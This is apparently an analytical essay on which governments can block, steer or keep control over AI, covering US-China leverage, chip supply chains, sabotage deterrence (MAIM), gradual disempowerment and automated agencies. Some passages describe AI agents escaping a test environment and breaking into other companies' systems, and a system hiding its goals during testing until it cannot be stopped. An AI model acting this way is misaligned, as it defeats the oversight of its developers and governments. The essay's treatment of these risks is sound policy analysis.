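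The Chinese government can block any model at home, and it steers its own companies more easily than Washington steers American ones. It has little direct power over American companies, but it can pressure the US government. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking equipment. Within a month the two countries struck a deal in which China suspended the controls for a year and the United States suspended a new rule extending its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Without that pressure, Washington is unlikely to have suspended a rule it had just issued, so China passes the counterfactual test here.

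China's main weakness is its supply of chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending his government's export policy, so he had a reason to exaggerate. If he is right, the gap will matter more as AI takes over work, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer AI workers, soldiers and researchers.

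Chinese open-weight models also limit American power. They limit Beijing's too, since neither government can recall the copies.

### The states that supply chipmakers

Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands is home to ASML. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of several chemicals and machines that chip factories use. Any of these governments could in principle stall the whole industry by banning exports.

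In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chemicals to South Korean chip and display makers. The Korean companies found other suppliers and kept producing, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Taiwan had more success in September 2025, when it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its representative office there. It suspended the restrictions two days later, after South Africa asked for talks. But South Africa buys few chips and had little to retaliate with.

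The third dispute began the same month, when the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars and appliances. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The Netherlands, a small state, couldn't withstand the consequences, and the Dutch minister suspended his order within two months.

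Any of these states would find it even harder to use a ban against the United States, and in practice they can use their vetoes more easily when they act alongside Washington. ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources made in San Diego, Taiwan relies on American military support, and American troops help defend Japan and South Korea.

The vetoes also take effect slowly. A ban on exporting tools or memory reduces the number of chips that companies can buy next year but doesn't affect the chips they already have. An intelligence explosion that took six months could therefore run largely on existing hardware, and the supply-chain states would have the least influence during the most important period. Afterwards, AI researchers might design substitutes for the Dutch and Japanese machines, although someone would still have to build the factories.

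### Markets, and states with none of these advantages

The European Union has no leading frontier company, but it has about 450 million fairly rich consumers. Its power over foreign companies depends on what they would lose by leaving. A company that earns 20 percent of its worldwide profit in the EU should accept a European demand that would reduce that profit by 5 percent, but it should leave rather than accept one that would reduce it by 30 percent. If the company can meet the demand with a separate European version, the EU influences only that version. Companies have already held back products, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld from the EU new models that could process images as well as text, citing uncertainty about regulation.

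This power will last only as long as companies need European customers. In an automated economy, Europeans might have less to spend if foreign companies received most of the income from AI. A company that sold mainly to other companies' AI systems might not need to sell to the European public at all.

A state with no frontier company, no part of the chip supply chain and no large market can still ban a model within its borders. But it has little control over what its people use instead, and it can't keep a foreign model running if the supplier or the supplier's government withdraws it. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the November chip rule exempts American companies from its license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. An American company can therefore build a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

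| Government | Blocking power | Steering power | Lasting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong at home, and abroad through chips | Some, mostly over timing and audience | The best prospects, if officials can check the AI systems they use |
| China | Strong at home, with some pressure on Washington through rare earths | Strong over its own companies | Good prospects, but limited by its chip supply |
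| Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Strong over future hardware, but slow and risky to use | Little when acting alone | Until others can make the same products |
| European Union | Strong in its own market | Some, over what companies sell there | Falls if companies need European customers less |
| Most other states | Within their own borders | Very little | Very little |

### The sabotage argument

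*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that has fallen behind in developing superintelligence might still be able to stop the leader by force. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

When one state's project is close to building transformative AI, rival governments have a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes. The state could gain a decisive strategic advantage over them, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone.

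Rival governments also have several ways to stop a leading government's AI project. Their spies can find out what the project is doing, and their hackers or recruited insiders can covertly spoil its training runs. If that fails, they can openly attack its power supply or cooling systems or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. The leading government expects this, so it has little to gain from a bid for dominance and holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

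If a lagging state can credibly threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects, it keeps a veto over the most dangerous ones. The veto doesn't extend to shaping AI development, because bombing a data center doesn't give anyone a say in what its owner builds next. Few states could use it, since it requires excellent spies and hackers, and probably nuclear weapons to deter retaliation. China could do it, and perhaps Russia, but not Kenya or Portugal. The veto would also weaken the leading government at home, because Washington could no longer decide alone whether an American project went ahead.

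### What sabotage requires

A rival has to detect the project in time. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the key assumption is that there is a level of AI progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems. Construction of a large data center is visible from space, but an intelligence explosion could begin in one that had looked the same for years. Even OpenAI was slow to notice its own agent's break-in in Australia. A foreign spy reading the company's internal messages might do better, but would still have to recognize the dangerous moment.

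*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more optimistic. It agrees that a stable standoff requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it, but points out that governments could make both easier, for example by admitting inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest inspections, with AI helping to protect commercial secrets.

Deterrence by sabotage also depends on attribution, because a threat works only if the other side knows who is making it. A hacker who secretly spoils a training run may delay it, but the company might blame a bug and start again, so its government would not learn that it had crossed a rival's red line. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because officials might blame a rival for an accident or for something an AI agent did without instructions.

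This leverage also depends on data centers being vulnerable. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's targeting of data centers with drones, which suggests that a country doesn't need frontier AI to threaten them. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states could protect data centers by hardening them, because a bunker would take years to build, giving rivals plenty of warning, and would still need electricity and chips from outside.

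But damaging a project is easier than ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed perhaps 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them. An AI company can keep copies of its weights in many places and resume training elsewhere. Suppose the leader is six months from superintelligence and its rival is twelve. If each successful attack delays the leader by two months, the rival needs three to catch up. After the first, the leader can prepare for the next two or retaliate.

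Finally, the leader has to give up rather than strike back, and the attacker has to stop once it has disabled the project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this works only if the important decision-makers already believe in the doctrine. A president who has never accepted it might treat an attack on a data center as the start of a war, which could turn nuclear. The paper adds that even a stable standoff could increase the danger from AI itself, since each side would want systems that strongly favor it and police its rivals. It concedes that an uncontrolled race would also raise the risk of escalation.

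Peter Wildeford criticized the idea of deterrence through sabotage in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead in AI permanent. They argued that capable states would threaten sabotage even without a written doctrine, and that stabilizing measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. For instance, governments could tell one another in advance which projects they would attack and how, and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

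This is a good reply to the charge that the doctrine creates the danger, but a weaker one to the doubts about detection and repeated attacks, because a state determined to stop a project can still fail. China and the United States probably have some veto over each other's largest and most visible projects, but that veto is least reliable in a fast intelligence explosion, when they would have the most reason to use it.

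### How competition strengthens and weakens control

Rivalry with China gives American officials a reason to control AI companies more tightly, because China could steal the weights or rent the chips. Both the Fable 5 directive and the November chip rule targeted foreign access. The same rivalry also gives officials a reason not to slow the companies down. AsiaOne reports that Bessent thinks American labs have to keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

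How much a government can reduce the risk by pausing depends on whether the other government pauses too. Suppose officials in both countries think that racing carries a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe for everyone. If one country pauses alone, the risk falls only to 8 percent, because the other continues, and the country that paused gives up its position in the race. If both pause, the risk falls to 2 percent and neither gains on the other.

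The counterfactual test includes only choices whose consequences officials would accept, so a rival can reduce a government's practical blocking power without interfering with its companies. The US government could legally stop every American training run, but it would be much less willing to do so while Chinese runs continued. An agreement that both governments could verify would restore this option, which neither will use alone.

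### The US–China dialogue

After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the leaders' September summit in Washington, the two governments set up the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, but the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

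The channel could help with the attribution problem. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had broken into other systems. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. A quick call might prevent a retaliatory strike, but the investor Stephen Wu pointed out that much depends on whether the two sides define an "incident" and on who answers on each side.

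Military channels between the United States and China have failed when relations were bad. Beijing suspended one in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. US and Chinese defense officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on November 2 and 3, but the Pentagon gave no details of what they had agreed.

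After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. A human who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds might satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it.

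The new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

So far, the talks have created ways to exchange warnings and perhaps testing methods. They haven't committed either government to slow or stop anything, so the problem in the example is almost unchanged. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by The Straits Times, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump feels free to talk because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, China catching up could make the talks harder at a time when both sides would need them more.

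### Games and models of state competition

Researchers have used Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, to study this competition. Players act as governments and AI companies, deciding what to research and which policies to adopt, and facilitators determine the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions over four years. It reports that races destabilized the simulated world and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation between states. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a session.

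In real talks on AI, as in the war games, officials have found it easier to announce agreements than to make them enforceable. But a game's designers decide how fast AI improves and how often sabotage works, which are the things people disagree about, and players risk nothing by starting a war. How often governments prevail in the games therefore reflects the rules as much as the world. Games can still reveal a move that nobody had thought of, or a plan that fails because two ministries misunderstand each other.

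Clancy and Naugle built a model from diagrams of how one factor affects another, starting with a single cabinet of chips and working up to data centers and then to a nation's total computing power. In the model, each nation invests in chips, electricity, water and skilled workers until one of these inputs runs short. A rival can respond by expanding its own supply or by attacking the first nation's with weapons, hacking or economic pressure. They expect a nation's AI capability to grow quickly, then slow down and level off as it reaches these limits, though foreign suppliers allow growth to continue for longer.

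The diagrams have not yet been turned into a simulation, so this pattern is still a hypothesis. The model also assumes that computing power determines national power, and it leaves out improvements in training efficiency, which could let a country with few chips catch up. Its basic unit is the nation, so it can't show whether a government or a company controls the computing power inside that nation.

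Clancy and Naugle provide a useful measure of sovereign AI, the name many governments give to AI they control themselves. They divide the computing power a nation controls independently by all the computing power it uses. A country that controls 1 unit and uses no other scores 100 percent, while one that controls 20 of the 100 units it uses scores 20 percent but has twenty times as much computing power of its own. They therefore measure national power separately, and a government that pursued only a high sovereignty score could end up independent but weak.

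### What middle powers can do

A middle power such as Britain, Japan or Canada can't match American or Chinese spending, but several together could afford a good deal of computing power. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help pay for a few "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One of these would have enough chips to train an advanced model today. Countries sharing a site would gain some control over the model and a fallback if a foreign supplier cut them off. But most of the chips would probably come from American companies, so the US government could stop new deliveries. The countries would also have to agree on who could use the site and for what.

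Governments could set joint conditions on market access without building a frontier model. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada have a combined economy about as large as the American one. In the earlier example, a company would leave a market worth 20 percent of its profit rather than accept a demand that cost it 30 percent. If the five markets together were worth 40 percent, the company would do better to comply. ASML, the Korean memory makers and Japan's chemical companies are also based in these markets, so the group could threaten the supply of chips as well as sales of AI.

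The US government would probably retaliate, and it could offer any member a better deal to leave the group. Canada dropped its digital services tax within days when it faced American pressure alone. A joint threat would be more credible if members agreed in advance to share the losses, for example by compensating a country that lost exports. Members would also have to make their demands during the run-up to transformative AI, while companies still need new hardware and customers in those countries.

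The most ambitious current proposal comes from British Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when he hosts their summit on November 27 and 28, 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists his four safeguards: humans would keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how companies manage those risks, and the public would share the benefits. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, will propose technical standards.

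Burnham needs American and Chinese consent for a G20 agreement. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying a Politico report, cites a senior figure who expects Britain to start with something like the "coalition of the willing" on Ukraine. Those countries have spent almost two years planning postwar security there without putting the plans into effect. Given Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, a text he would sign might contain little that companies don't already promise.

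Timing is also a problem. In a letter that Burnham cited, AISI said that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait for the 2027 summit, yet Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that his government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Britain is therefore delaying a law that it could pass alone and that would give it modest power, in the hope of an agreement that would give it more but depends on Washington and Beijing.

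Britain could require independent testing before a model is sold there. The law would bind only companies that wanted British customers, but other countries could copy it, and each one that did would increase the revenue a company lost by leaving these markets. AISI could do the testing for governments that have no experts of their own. This coalition could start without American or Chinese consent, but it could not stop a project that a company in either country kept for internal use.

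## Whether AI systems take over the work of governing

Britain's AI Security Institute can test a foreign company's model because it employs people who understand models. In the automated economy, AI systems might do that testing, along with most of the work that soldiers, judges and tax inspectors do now. A government that used AI this way could be more capable than any government today, but its citizens and even its ministers might have little influence over it.

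### How a state could stay strong while its people lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence their governments deliberately, by voting, protesting or going to court, but also without intending to, because they supply most of what a government runs on, including taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that neglects their health and schooling therefore ends up with less revenue and a weaker army. The police also come from the population, so a ruler who treats people too harshly can't be sure the police will obey.

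AI could remove governments' reasons for depending on their people one at a time, without anyone planning it. Governments would feel pressure to automate their armies before rivals did. AI administrators would be cheaper and faster than human ones, and rulers might prefer officials who never form factions or refuse an order on principle. Crime might fall and public services improve. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably and still hold elections but have less and less influence over the government's decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic freedoms or even necessities. Public payments to replace lost wages wouldn't restore people's influence, because the government would no longer need the people who depended on it.

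The argument holds only if governments served citizens because they needed them, if AI can replace what citizens supply, if votes and courts can't make up for the loss, and if nobody reverses the process in time.

### What governments have needed from people

Much historical evidence supports the first premise. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after four years of mass warfare. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies that educated their workers to grow richer, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn them into democracies about two generations later. Governments have also responded to fear. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that industrial countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions.

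But governments don't withdraw rights as soon as they stop needing the people who hold them. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Retired people don't earn wages or serve in the army, yet public pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, partly because retired people vote. A defender of the argument could reply that workers expect to retire, so a government that cut pensions would anger people it still needs. No country has yet stopped needing workers, so there is no evidence of how pensioners would fare in one that did.

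The second premise depends on the technology. Governments could in principle replace taxes on wages with taxes on AI companies and consumption. McBride expects AI to make societies more complex, so that states will need capable bureaucracies even more than they do now. He may well be right, but AI systems might staff those bureaucracies instead of people.

Replacing soldiers and police with AI would matter most, because their refusal to follow orders checks a government even when elections don't. In October 1989 the East German government assembled police and soldiers in Leipzig to stop a demonstration of about 70,000 people, but these forces let it pass. The government fell within weeks. Autonomous drones would refuse an order to stop a demonstration only if someone had designed them to.

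### The evidence from oil states

Governments funded by oil are the closest existing case of states that don't need their citizens' taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states, because their income comes from rents on a resource. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that AI would give other governments, and companies too, the same incentives. A government earns a return on schools when they produce taxable workers, but loses that return if its money comes from AI companies instead. Drago and Laine use this to answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers. They reply that parents might, but nobody with money would have a financial reason to fund the schools.

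Oil states have differed widely, however, in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, attribute such differences to the threats rulers face. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, so he had reason to buy his people's loyalty.

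Norway did even better. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most stable democracies. But Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it, because Norway was already a democracy with honest, competent officials when it found oil.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. A country may depend on oil because its rulers never let other industries grow, and those rulers may also be the reason it isn't a democracy. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), object that earlier studies didn't rule out such hidden differences between countries. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship. The link is clearer in data from after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign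 companies and began to keep most of the profits. Part of the dispute is about what the claim means. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that some scholars mean that oil makes governments less democratic, while others mean that it helps existing autocracies survive.

The economists Caselli and Tesei found that the effect of a sudden rise in resource income on a country's political system depends on the system it already has. The rise had no effect in democracies, made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic, and hardly changed deeply entrenched ones. If AI income works like oil income, it should do the most political damage where rulers are only partly accountable, and established democracies should be fairly safe.

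AI could be worse than oil for several reasons. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Drago and Laine also expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove the threat of revolt that made Oman's sultan generous. Above all, every oil state has still needed people as soldiers, police and officials. We can therefore learn from oil states how a government behaves when it stops needing its people's taxes, but not how it would behave if it stopped needing people at all.

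The comparison with oil states is also imperfect, because most oil governments own the oil, whereas AI profits go first to private companies. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing five AI companies might respond less to its voters and more to those companies.

### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a narrow corridor between two kinds of failure. They call a state too weak to keep order or protect rights an absent Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and a state too strong for its society a despotic Leviathan. Countries stay in the corridor only if the state and society grow stronger together, so a technology that strengthens one much faster than the other can push a country out. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think AI could push a country into either kind of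 failure.

Cheap AI monitoring would push government toward despotism. Police now look at most camera footage only after someone reports a crime, but an AI system could watch all of it live. The state could then enforce every law fully, including laws that legislators assumed nobody would fully enforce. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall software that let cars roll slowly past stop signs at empty intersections. Human drivers do this all the time and police mostly ignore it, but regulators can see every case when software does it. A government that could see people's behavior just as clearly could find an offense by almost anyone it disliked. Centralization would add to the danger, because a few leaders could direct an entire ministry without persuading thousands of officials to cooperate.

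A country would move toward the absent Leviathan if companies and citizens gained powerful AI much sooner than the state did. Bullock and colleagues expect people to use AI to build financial structures and false identities that tax inspectors can't untangle. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more transactions than any regulator could follow. A court that can hear thousands of cases a year might receive millions, all competently argued. People who could no longer get a ruling would turn to private arbitrators and security firms, and would then have less reason to pay for public courts and police.

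The same country could fail in both ways. For example, its police could use AI to watch every resident while its regulators were unable to audit the company that supplied the system. The state would be despotic toward ordinary people but have little power over the company. This combination seems more likely than either failure alone, since individuals are easier to monitor than large companies with their own AI.

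### An agency that automates in stages

Suppose a national agency decides 10,000 disability claims every working day. At first, its AI system reads each medical file and drafts a decision, which a caseworker checks against the file and signs. In 2025, Bullock and colleagues reviewed US government uses of AI and found that most played this kind of supporting role. The caseworkers have decided claims themselves for years, so they notice when a draft is wrong.

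The drafts become so reliable that the agency lets the system decide claims itself. Caseworkers now only hear appeals and check a sample. If a proper check takes half an hour, each caseworker can do about 14 a day, so five can check 70 files a day, or 0.7 percent of the total. That can be enough to catch a repeated mistake. If the system makes the same mistake in 1 percent of claims, the five should come across about 14 examples in a month of 20 working days. Whether they can still recognize a mistake matters more than how few files they check.

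We can measure this ability with the same kind of subtraction that Dahl used for power:

judgment = P(reject, given a bad decision) − P(reject, given a good decision)

Experts can plant bad decisions among the files and count how many the caseworkers catch. Suppose that in the first year caseworkers reject 80 percent of the bad decisions and 5 percent of the good ones, a difference of 75 percentage points. Ten years later they reject 4 percent of each. They still have a veto, and the agency can still report that they overturn 400 of every 10,000 decisions they review, but they can no longer tell bad decisions from good ones.

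AI systems can take over the work of governing without any change in the law. If a system decides claims, the caseworkers who learned the job by deciding them eventually retire, and their successors have only watched the system do it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar loop, in which institutions bypass human judgment because it is slow, and the judgment then weakens from disuse. In the paper's simulation, the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. These figures depend on assumptions Sahoo chose, so they are not forecasts, but the loop is plausible.

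Finally, the system starts to set its own rules. It decides which evidence counts and what "unable to work" means, and revises its guidance every week. A board of officials approves each revision after reading a summary and a forecast of its effects, both written by the system. The earlier test of planting a bad rule no longer works, because it requires someone outside the system who knows what a bad rule looks like. The board could still order the system switched off, but the agency has only five trained caseworkers and, at 14 files a day each, would need more than 700 the next morning.

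Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why it matters that people can find errors in automated government decisions. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated matching of tax and welfare records to claim that it had overpaid people. The method spread a year's earnings evenly over every two-week period. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year, including the months when they were properly receiving unemployment benefits. People could show the error with simple arithmetic, yet it took years of complaints and lawsuits before the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. A similar error might never reach a court if no person could follow the rules that produced it.

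### Abrupt loss of control

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every AI system obeys its instructions. An AI system that processes benefits claims might do exactly what it was told while the agency as a whole stops responding to claimants, officials and voters. Many researchers worry more about an abrupt loss of control, in which a very capable system has goals its developers never intended, hides them during testing, and acts on them once it expects that nobody can stop it.

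After that point, none of the powers discussed so far would help. A recall order or a fine works on a company, but the company would have lost control too. Officials who seized the company would gain its offices and staff but not the system. They could cut the electricity to the system's data center, but by then the system might be running in several other countries. If it also controlled the army's drones, the government might not be able to reach the data center. Testing, licensing and limits on chips can make such a disaster less likely, but only if governments use them beforehand. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped their test environment, but they couldn't stop OpenAI from finding out or from pausing its training.

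If researchers learned to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, they would largely remove the danger that the systems abruptly take over. But Kulveit and colleagues think people could still lose influence gradually, because competition would push them to hand over more and more decisions to systems that worked as requested. Carvalho adds that obedient systems raise the old political problem of who controls the people in power, in this case those who control the AI. He explores a scenario he considers possible but unlikely, in which a small elite gains power at everyone else's expense. Kulveit and colleagues think such an elite might eventually hand its own decisions to AI as well.

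Gradually handing the work of government to AI could also make an abrupt AI takeover easier. A system with hidden goals would normally have to break into a country's police databases and weapons systems, but it wouldn't need to if the government had already put AI in charge of them.

### Laws that require human decisions

Legislators could prevent some of this by reserving certain decisions for people. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions, including where national law authorizes such decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score produced by software is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so having a person sign off at the end does not always take a decision outside the rule.

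Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that law can control autonomous AI. Law works by telling persons what they ought to do and punishing them if they don't, but an AI agent isn't a legal person and can't meaningfully be punished. He thinks authoritarian states have the same problem. But the law has long dealt with dangerous things that can't be punished, such as dogs and collapsing bridges, by holding their owners responsible. His argument is stronger when the government owns the AI. An agency that can't function without an AI system will be reluctant to admit that the system broke the law, and trade secrecy may prevent anyone else from proving it.

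Kulveit and colleagues see mandatory human oversight as mostly a stopgap. The more useful AI becomes, the more agencies and companies lose by making it wait for a person, and the harder they will look for ways around the rule. Countries that keep people in charge might also fall behind those that don't, until the most powerful states are the ones whose citizens have the least say. Legislators could reduce these losses by requiring oversight only for a few kinds of decisions, such as using force, imprisoning people and changing the rules that AI systems follow. Outside combat, few of these decisions have to be made in seconds.

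The law would also have to ensure that the officials who sign decisions keep the skill to make them themselves. Aviation regulators encourage airline pilots to fly by hand regularly so that they don't forget how. The benefits agency could have its caseworkers decide a few hundred claims a day without the system, and compare their decisions with the system's. This would be slower, more expensive and probably less accurate, so every year a finance ministry would propose cutting it.

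### Whether voters will act in time

Voters can demand protections while governments still need them to earn wages, pay taxes and staff the police. They could, for example, demand a constitutional right to a share of AI income, or a rule that human officers must command armed units. Norway's experience and Caselli and Tesei's findings suggest that strong institutions can survive a large influx of new income if they exist before it arrives.

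These two protections wouldn't be equally durable, because a right to income lasts only as long as someone can make the government pay. Judges can order it to, but they rely on officials and police to carry out their orders. If those officials and police were AI systems under the president's control, the right would depend on the president's goodwill. Voters would therefore do well to decide who commands the systems that use force before deciding how to divide the money.

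People may see little reason to act while they still can. Each step toward automation brings faster service or lower taxes right away, while the loss of influence comes later and nobody can say exactly when it happened. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring this loss, for instance by tracking how complex laws have become and how much of the work AI does in courts, policymaking and security. Planting errors in agencies such as the one above would warn voters more directly.

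### More capable officials and citizens

AI could also make people better at governing. Officials have always had too little time and memory to consider more than a few options, and Bullock and colleagues think AI could ease both limits. Better software could be fairer too. They note that the US tax agency audits many recipients of a tax credit for low-income workers, partly because simple software can check their returns. A more capable system could handle the complicated returns of the rich, which simple software can't.

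Citizens could also benefit from AI assistants that explain new laws to those affected, or take part in public consultations for people who don't have time. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual voters that could represent their views on thousands of questions. If a twin were wrong, or someone tampered with it, the government would be responding to opinions the voter did not hold. People who left politics to their twins might also stop forming the opinions that the twins are meant to represent.

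Greater capability doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. In one case Bullock and colleagues cite, a machine-learning model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. But the tax department had no clear process for acting on the findings and often responded late or inconsistently.

Used well, though, AI could restore some of the judgment that officials lose through automation. In the benefits agency, a claimants' association could have its own AI system examine each week's guidance. Suppose the system finds that a revision would deny benefits to most people whose illness comes and goes, and explains this in one page with ten real case files attached. A board member who could never have found the problem in the guidance could check it by reading those files. The association's system would have to come from a different developer than the agency's,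 since two copies of one model might share a blind spot or hidden loyalty. The board would also need at least one person who still knew how to decide a claim.

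## What government experience built now would be worth

Many people who want to influence how AI turns out are now deciding whether to spend the next few years in government. The value of that experience depends only partly on whether governments stay decisive, because even a decisive government might not need what they have learned. But a benefits agency that runs on AI still needs someone who knows how to decide a claim, and people mostly learn that by doing the job.

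### The argument for joining now

Government experience takes years to build, while a crisis over AI could arise within a day. Someone who already works in the right agency can influence the response without first having to learn how the agency works, which would take an outsider too long. This argument has four premises: governments will be decisive when it matters, the institutions where people gain experience today will still make the decisions, the leaders of those institutions will consult experienced people, and AI won't have made those people's skills much less valuable by then.

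80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has been sympathetic to this argument. In *How not to lose your job to AI* (2025), its co-founder Benjamin Todd listed getting things done in government among the skills he expected to become more valuable. After the midterm elections, Wiblin argued in another 80,000 Hours piece, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, that the next two years may be the most important ever for AI and that Congress can make progress on it despite the president's veto.

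Some people who work on AI safety are certain that governments won't intervene in time to matter, and others are certain that they will. Settling that disagreement wouldn't settle the other three premises. Suppose that in 2029 a president orders a company to stop a training run that it would otherwise have continued. The government is decisive by the counterfactual test. An AI specialist at the Commerce Department might still have contributed nothing, because the president decided with five aides in a new White House office and didn't consult her. Or the aides might have called her and learned nothing they hadn't already learned from their AI system. Her experience mattered only if the order would have been different, or less effective, without her.

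### What the experience consists of

Government experience combines several things that people acquire at different speeds and lose at different speeds.

Knowledge of procedure and legal authority includes knowing which statute allows an action, which office must sign it and who is likely to object. A new official can learn an agency's main rules in about a year, but needs several more to learn how it works in practice. Statutes last a long time. Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a law from 1917, and Commerce used a 2018 act against Fable 5. Executive orders are less durable. Officials who had mastered President Biden's 2023 reporting rules for large training runs lost most of the benefit when President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

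AI can already do much of the work of finding and comparing statutes. It is less helpful with unwritten practices or decisions the government keeps private. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that AI policy is developing through individual enforcement actions because events move faster than formal rulemaking, and that these actions start to function like a rule as they accumulate. The June directive was a private letter. The official who drafted it knows which alternatives the department rejected, but an AI system would know only if someone gave it the drafts and meeting notes. Officials' advantage over AI will shrink as agencies record more of their work and let AI systems read it.

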